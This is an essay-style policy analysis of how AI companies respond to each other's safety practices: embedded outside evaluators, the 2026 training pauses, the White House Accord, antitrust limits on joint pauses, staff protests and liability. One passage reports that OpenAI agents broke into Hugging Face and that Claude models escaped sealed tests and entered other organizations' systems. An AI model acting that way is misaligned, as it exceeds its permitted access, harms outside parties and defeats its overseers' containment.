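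A weaker version of the promise soon spread more widely. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, a voluntary plan. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Google, Meta and xAI were probably responding to the president more than to Anthropic. Nvidia signed too, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had not joined Altman and Elon Musk in backing Amodei's call earlier that month, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

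Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, raised doubts about independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

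The arrangement with METR is much stronger. By 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute, but it can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and one of them, SecureBio, needs approval before it publishes.

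OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise. The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are much narrower than employee-like access. METR will look for misbehavior in one large training run. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The blogger thezvi, who compiled these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

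Access to staff is also limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, thought only two of the four organizations could talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

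OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The pilot goes further than most earlier outside testing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, whereas Apollo had less than two weeks to test Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo can also publicly explain what it wasn't able to check. But Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The published terms support him, though he may hold a grudge.

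Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company commits to a safety measure, its rivals find it harder to call the measure impractical. Anthropic had shown for a month that employee-like access was possible, but OpenAI still offered less. OpenAI linked its program to the White House Accord and announced the program the week California sued the company over its safety record, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A rival's example seems to explain Altman's promise, but political pressure may explain more of what OpenAI has delivered.

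The other companies have more left to do. On 3 December the Accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board review of their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). An auditor could meet that deadline with far less access than METR has at Anthropic.

### The training pauses of 2026

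OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training in the same summer. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had taken a two-week pause from some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Axios reported that OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic announced a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September, after more trouble with its agents.

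Incidents involving their own models explain both companies' pauses better than imitation does, although the dates would allow Anthropic to have copied OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had found that Claude models had left supposedly sealed tests and entered other organizations' systems. If Anthropic's pause had already lasted several weeks by 31 August, it also began before OpenAI announced its own.

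Google, Meta and xAI compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but announced no comparable pause in training. If competition had spread the pauses, at least one of the three might have paused too. More likely, OpenAI and Anthropic each reacted to faults in their own systems. The attack on Hugging Face may have prompted Anthropic to look harder for similar incidents, but that would mean it learned from a rival's accident rather than copied the rival's policy.

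Because both companies stopped some work in August, pausing probably put each at less of a disadvantage than stopping alone would have. We therefore can't infer from this episode how long one company would pause if its closest rival kept going.

### Sixteen companies, one set of promises

The White House commitments of 2023 are useful for comparing promises with practice because every signatory accepted the same eight. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed in July 2023, and twelve other companies had joined by July 2024, but xAI never signed.

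Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. All sixteen companies had made the commitments, but the public evidence supported an average score of only 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting the weights of unreleased models, with an average of 17%. Eleven, including Meta, scored zero. They may have protected their weights without disclosing it, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. Apple also had less than six months after signing to publish anything.

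A high score doesn't guarantee careful work either. Internal red-teaming is a yes-or-no indicator, so a company could satisfy it with a week of testing or six months. OpenAI ranked first on evidence that includes 2024, when it squeezed its main catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%. They may have learned from one another, but they are also some of the largest AI developers, with the most staff to write reports, so membership alone may have had little effect.

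### Comparing the cases

In the table, a follower is a rival that adopted or announced a similar change within a year. Each share is the proportion of the first mover's four main rivals that followed.

| Change | First mover | Followers and delay | Followed within a year | Outside pressure | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stricter** | | | | | |
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, 3 months; Google, 8; Meta and xAI, 17 | 2 of 4 | Seoul deadline, especially for Meta and xAI | All published one, mostly with weak commitments |
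| Biological safeguards | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, 2 months | At least 1 of 4 | Little; the companies' own tests mattered more | Both added them to released products |
| Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, same day | 1 of 4 so far | Security incidents, White House Accord | Work has begun at Anthropic; OpenAI's terms are narrower than its promise |
| **Looser** | | | | | |
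| Military use | OpenAI, January 2024 | Anthropic, 5 months; Meta, 10; Google, 13 | 2 of 4 | Pentagon demand | Military work followed |
| Shorter testing | OpenAI, by May 2024 | None documented | 0 of 4 | Race to release models | OpenAI hurried some tests, then allowed more time |
| Pictures of public figures | xAI, August 2024 | OpenAI, 7 months | 1 of 4 | None known | Both released the feature |
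| Broad competitor clause | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google, 4 months; OpenAI, 6 | 2 of 4 | None known | No company has publicly used one |
| Sexual chat | xAI, July 2025 | OpenAI, 3 months | 1 of 4 | None known | OpenAI announced it, then shelved it |
| Sexualized edits of real people | xAI, December 2025 | None known | 0 of 4 so far | Regulators opposed it | xAI partly retreated |
| "Any lawful use" term | xAI, February 2026 | OpenAI, days; Google, 2 months | 2 of 4 so far | Pentagon order | Companies signed contracts |
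| Dropping a general promise to pause | Anthropic, February 2026 | None known | 0 of 4 so far | Political climate, according to Anthropic | The new policy is in force |

Across all rows, rivals followed a stricter practice in 4 of 12 possible cases (33%) and a looser one in 8 of 32 (25%). By this count, stricter practices spread slightly more readily than looser ones. That would be surprising evidence against the claim of a race to the bottom, but small changes in how cases are counted can reverse the result.

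If signing the White House Accord counts as following Anthropic on evaluators, the stricter share rises to 58%. If Google's withdrawal from the drone contest counts as a fourth stricter case, which no rival followed, the stricter share would instead fall to 25%. Some companies had nothing to loosen. xAI had no military ban to drop, and Anthropic could not have followed xAI on images because Claude doesn't make photorealistic ones. Excluding those cases raises the looser share to 28%.

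There are so few cases that if one more rival had adopted a stricter practice, that share would be 42%. The cases also aren't independent, since the same five companies appear in all of them. Anthropic moved first in all three stricter cases and OpenAI was the first to follow each time, so the table may only show that OpenAI watches Anthropic closely.

The choice of cases is another problem, because journalists and watchdog groups look for broken promises and may overlook a company that quietly adds a precaution, particularly if nobody copies it. Stricter practices that failed to spread are therefore the easiest cases to miss, and including more of them would lower the share of stricter practices that spread.

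### Comparing changes of similar cost

A one-year limit also undercounts changes that take longer to carry out. Suppose two companies decide on the same day to follow a rival. Fern removes a ban from its usage policy the next morning, while Grove hires a security team and takes 14 months to protect its models properly. The table would list Fern as a follower and Grove as a holdout, although both decided equally quickly. Counting announcements would have the opposite effect and overcount followers, since Altman could match Amodei's promise in a day without doing anything to carry it out.

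Changes to policy documents are the easiest to compare. Two rivals published frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first one, and two added competitor clauses within six months of its broader version. A clause takes only a paragraph to write, so the small difference in speed means little. Text that takes little effort to write seems to spread about equally well whether it makes practices stricter or looser.

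Among product changes, biological safeguards spread more readily than sexual content. OpenAI put the safeguards into use but shelved its plan for erotica, partly because the safeguards affect a narrow range of requests, whereas sexual content drew objections from staff, advisers and investors. The comparison at least shows that rivals don't copy a looser product simply because one company offers it.

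Contracts for sensitive systems suggest the opposite. Accepting the "any lawful use" term and admitting outside evaluators both require difficult negotiations about confidential work. OpenAI announced its classified deal four days after officials confirmed xAI's, but took nine weeks to agree on terms with evaluators, and those terms were narrower than Altman had promised. The Pentagon offered money, set a deadline and punished Anthropic for refusing. No customer is known to have threatened to leave OpenAI if its evaluators couldn't read internal messages. This difference in outside pressure explains the result better than a general preference for looser rules.

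There is hardly any evidence that companies copy rivals' changes to the most expensive limits, whether stricter or looser. No company has clearly lengthened its testing or strengthened a promise to pause because a rival did, and none has clearly followed OpenAI in shortening its tests or Anthropic in withdrawing its general promise to pause. These limits matter most if the danger is catastrophic, but the table can't show whether competition tightens or loosens them.

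### Spreading in name only

A stricter practice can become much weaker as it spreads. Suppose one company lets evaluators inspect 100 internal systems, a second allows 40, and a third hires an auditor who reads a few summaries. All three can claim independent evaluation, and a table like the one above would list the second and third as followers, even though each gave less access than the company before it.

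That is still an improvement if the second and third companies allowed nothing before. OpenAI's terms look weak compared with Altman's promise and Anthropic's agreement with METR, but they give outsiders more time inside the company than the summer pilots did. Weak copies do harm when they replace something stronger, or when they lead a government to believe it no longer needs to act.

The frameworks gave companies a reason to add biological safeguards in 2025, but Google and OpenAI also wrote competitor clauses into theirs. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The law could turn vague documents into binding commitments, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less in the next version.

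## What has stopped a loosening from spreading?

In the three-firm example, Bell followed Arden because the disadvantages of keeping the restriction had come to outweigh the benefits. A law, an agreement with rivals, staff protests or the prospect of paying damages could each have changed that balance. AI companies have faced all four, with mixed results.

### Laws that make companies keep their word

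A legal minimum stops companies from loosening restrictions to match each other because no rival can win customers by going below it. American state laws on AI safety are weaker, mostly holding companies to promises they wrote themselves.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new models. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework.

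SB 53 lets a company change its framework without anyone's approval, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and published the new text with its reasons. The law didn't prevent that year's clearest weakening of a framework, but it should discourage unannounced edits like Meta's in March 2025, so that rivals and the public can at least see who moved first.

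New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has much the same design. Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. An audit can catch a company that ignores its framework, but if the auditor only checks the company's conduct against that framework, the company can make the audit easier to pass by weakening the framework.

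The European Union's AI Act comes closer to setting a real minimum. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to evaluate them, reduce the serious risks they find and report serious incidents, even if they delete safeguards from their own frameworks. The European Commission gained the power to fine these providers only in August 2026, so it is too early to know how much they will have to do in practice. The EU's ban on undressing tools is firmer still, because a company can't make them legal by changing its policy.

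### Promises between rivals

Neither Bell nor Cole would have restored their restriction alone, but they could have done so together. American competition law makes such joint decisions risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they normally skip this step and condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. If Bell and Cole agreed not to sell a use that customers want, a court might treat this as two competitors restricting output.

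Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied these rules to a proposal for developers to stop work on any model that fails tests for dangerous abilities, and for rivals to stop work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the companies come to pause.

| How the pause comes about | Competition-law risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Little, because there is no agreement |
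| Companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable; a court may condemn it outright |
| Each promises the same outside auditor to pause if any company's model fails | Uncertain; objective tests would help the companies' case |
| A law requires it | None |

A promise in OpenAI's charter could run into this problem. OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead argues that OpenAI could stop competing without the other company's consent, but would presumably need that consent to assist it, which could turn the promise into an illegal agreement.

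Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive in court, including testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. But fear of a lawsuit may still deter companies. He suggests amending a 1993 law on joint research. The law makes courts weigh the benefits of such work and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss, but it excludes agreements to restrict sales. Felstead would make an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

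He also proposes an exemption for sharing information about dangerous models, copied from a 2015 cybersecurity law. He suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issue new guidelines to replace the ones they withdrew in December 2024. Companies could also ask the Justice Department how it would view a planned collaboration. Guidance is quicker to get than a new law, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing.

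Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, on 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued, claiming that the companies had made an illegal deal to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to the companies doing it together.

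Public support for a rival's essay seems weak evidence of a deal, particularly since courts have refused to treat unspoken coordination as a violation. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This supports the idea that the companies face a collective action problem, but the employees asked the government to support a global effort and didn't commit any company to slow down.

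Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was suspicious of companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could discuss safety without a waiver.

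Ferguson and Lehane could both be right, because warning rivals about a dangerous ability is legally safer for a company than agreeing with them to slow down or hold back the models that have it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the government's 2014 policy on sharing cybersecurity information is a useful model for technical warnings, but doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

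An industry standards body might be a safer route, since the 1993 law also makes courts weigh the benefits when such a body develops standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed creating one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. No binding promise between AI companies is known to have kept any restriction in place.

### The White House accord

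The accord of 29 September 2026 is the closest the companies have come to a joint promise. Its six signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to prevent the models from breaking into other systems. Each also promised an internal team to check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee both.

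The accord is not legally binding and leaves most of the important choices to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing. The accord's four layers of control don't include a minimum testing window, a promise to pause or a limit on military use. A company could drop a promise to pause and still comply, as long as its remaining controls worked. This is consistent with Gan's model, which predicts that an accord will have little effect if it lets each company choose its own speed.

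The voluntary accord on AI standards gives signatories no way to penalize a rival that breaks its word. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". Microsoft, Palantir and the chipmaker AMD sent executives to the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

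The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Common standards could stop them from competing by loosening restrictions, but Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise competition-law concerns.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Its members met the signatories on 3 December. According to CNA, besides hiring auditors, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and announce how they would put their controls in place by the end of the month. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The December announcement set deadlines for work that was still to be done, and the auditors are due to start a month before the deadline for the standards they might use.

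### Why Google's staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

Google's employees forced the company out of Project Maven in 2018, when more than 4,000 of them signed a petition, but they couldn't stop its classified deal with the Pentagon in 2026. Close to 600 signed a letter against that deal when news of it leaked. About a week later the number had reached around a thousand, according to a Google DeepMind researcher quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

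A former employee who resigned over Maven blamed layoffs, which have weakened workers throughout the industry, and Google's closure of many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. Layoffs are probably a weaker explanation for DeepMind's researchers, because rivals would gladly hire them. The loss of places to organize fits the smaller number of signatures better.

Secrecy may also have helped Google. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues still hadn't heard of the deal, because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed. But some people knew early, including Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, who wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent it.

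Google could also argue that its rivals had already accepted the Pentagon's term, and that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. In 2018 it gave up one contract, but by April 2026 it had seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing. This greater risk is probably the most important difference between the two cases, though it doesn't make staff pressure useless.

OpenAI had signed under similar pressure. Its deal led to dissent among staff, customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation, and OpenAI then tightened its surveillance terms. Customers may have influenced that change more than staff did, and the Pentagon kept its main demand. OpenAI's staff also helped stop its planned erotica feature, which the company had announced months before it was ready. These cases suggest that employees have more influence when they learn of a plan early, have outside support and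 ask for something the company can give up without much harm to itself.

### Making companies pay for harm to outsiders

Suppose dropping a safeguard would earn a company $30 million a year but add a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm to people who aren't its customers. The expected harm is $100 million a year. The company gains by dropping the safeguard if it pays for none of that harm, but if it has to pay for all of it, it loses $70 million a year on average, even if every rival has dropped the same safeguard.

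Now suppose the company can pay only $2 billion before it goes bankrupt. Its expected liability falls to $20 million, so it drops the safeguard after all. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning a court can order it to pay more than it has. Liability is weakest against catastrophes because this problem gets worse as the possible harm grows.

Compulsory insurance could help. If the company had to insure the full $10 billion, an insurer that understood the risk would charge roughly $100 million a year more once the safeguard was gone, so the company would keep the safeguard. But if the insurer charged the same price without checking, the company would drop the safeguard, gain the whole $30 million and leave the insurer with the risk. Economists call this weakening of caution moral hazard.

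Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance is most likely to reduce harm overall when it covers catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because markets do little to prevent them. Insurers can inspect companies, set conditions for cover and pay for safety research. But critics have found insurers that won business by setting prices too low, much as competing rating agencies gave ratings that were too generous. In response, Trout proposes requiring major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialized insurer they jointly own. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which might benefit from such a rule. Even a specialized insurer could also run out of money.

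Making a firm pay for its mistakes can stop a loosening from spreading for a time, as it did when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could return bad loans to mortgage lenders. The evidence from AI is weaker. The eight states' lawsuits may have contributed to OpenAI's stricter measures against child abuse material, but the company had other reasons to act.

### When the government wants fewer restrictions

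These protections are much weaker when a government customer asks for the loosening. American courts often shield contractors from lawsuits over military equipment built to the government's specifications. It isn't clear how far that shield covers AI, but people harmed by a foreign army's software would struggle to sue its developer anyway. A company that refuses the government at its employees' request also risks what happened to Anthropic.

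If several AI companies jointly refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term, the government could treat their refusal as an illegal boycott. It would be both the customer they refused and the enforcer of competition law. The leaders of the task force that met the accord's signatories include Ferguson, whose agency enforces that law, and Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic.

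State laws on safety frameworks don't limit what the Pentagon may do with a model, and the EU's AI Act exempts military uses. Congress could do much more. The Pentagon's contracts allow only lawful uses, so a federal ban on mass surveillance using purchased data would limit every supplier's contract at once, and no company could win business by offering to ignore it. But the government would have to agree to restrict itself.
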